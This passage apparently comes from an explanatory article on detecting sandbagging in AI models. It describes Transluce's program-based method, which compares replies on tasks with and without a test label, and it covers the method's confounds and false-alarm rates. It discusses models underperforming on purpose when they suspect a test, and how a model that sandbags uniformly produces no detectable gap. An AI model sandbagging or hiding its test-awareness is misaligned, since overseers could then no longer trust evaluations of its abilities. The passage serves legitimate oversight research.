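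Even a real gap might not be sandbagging, because the label might lead the subject model to spend its reply on safety precautions instead of the coding problem, which the judge would rate lower. The subject model might also sandbag without producing a gap, if it treats the unlabelled tasks as tests too and does equally badly on both versions. This is plausible for Transluce's example, which calls for tasks that could belong to a benchmark. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, descriptions of Claude's activations sometimes named the benchmark a task came from.

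Transluce hypothesizes more broadly that any well-defined question about a model can be written as one of these programs. That may be right, but someone still has to judge whether the program expresses the question they had in mind, as with a formal specification.

The plan has an advantage over an oracle, which gives an answer without evidence. A user can read the program, look at the replies and rerun the experiment with new tasks. In the example with 1,000 types of task, a second run would again flag about five of the seven real cases, but only about one of the 29 false alarms. The user can't check types of task that the oversight model never suggests, so finding no sandbagging would be much weaker evidence than finding some.
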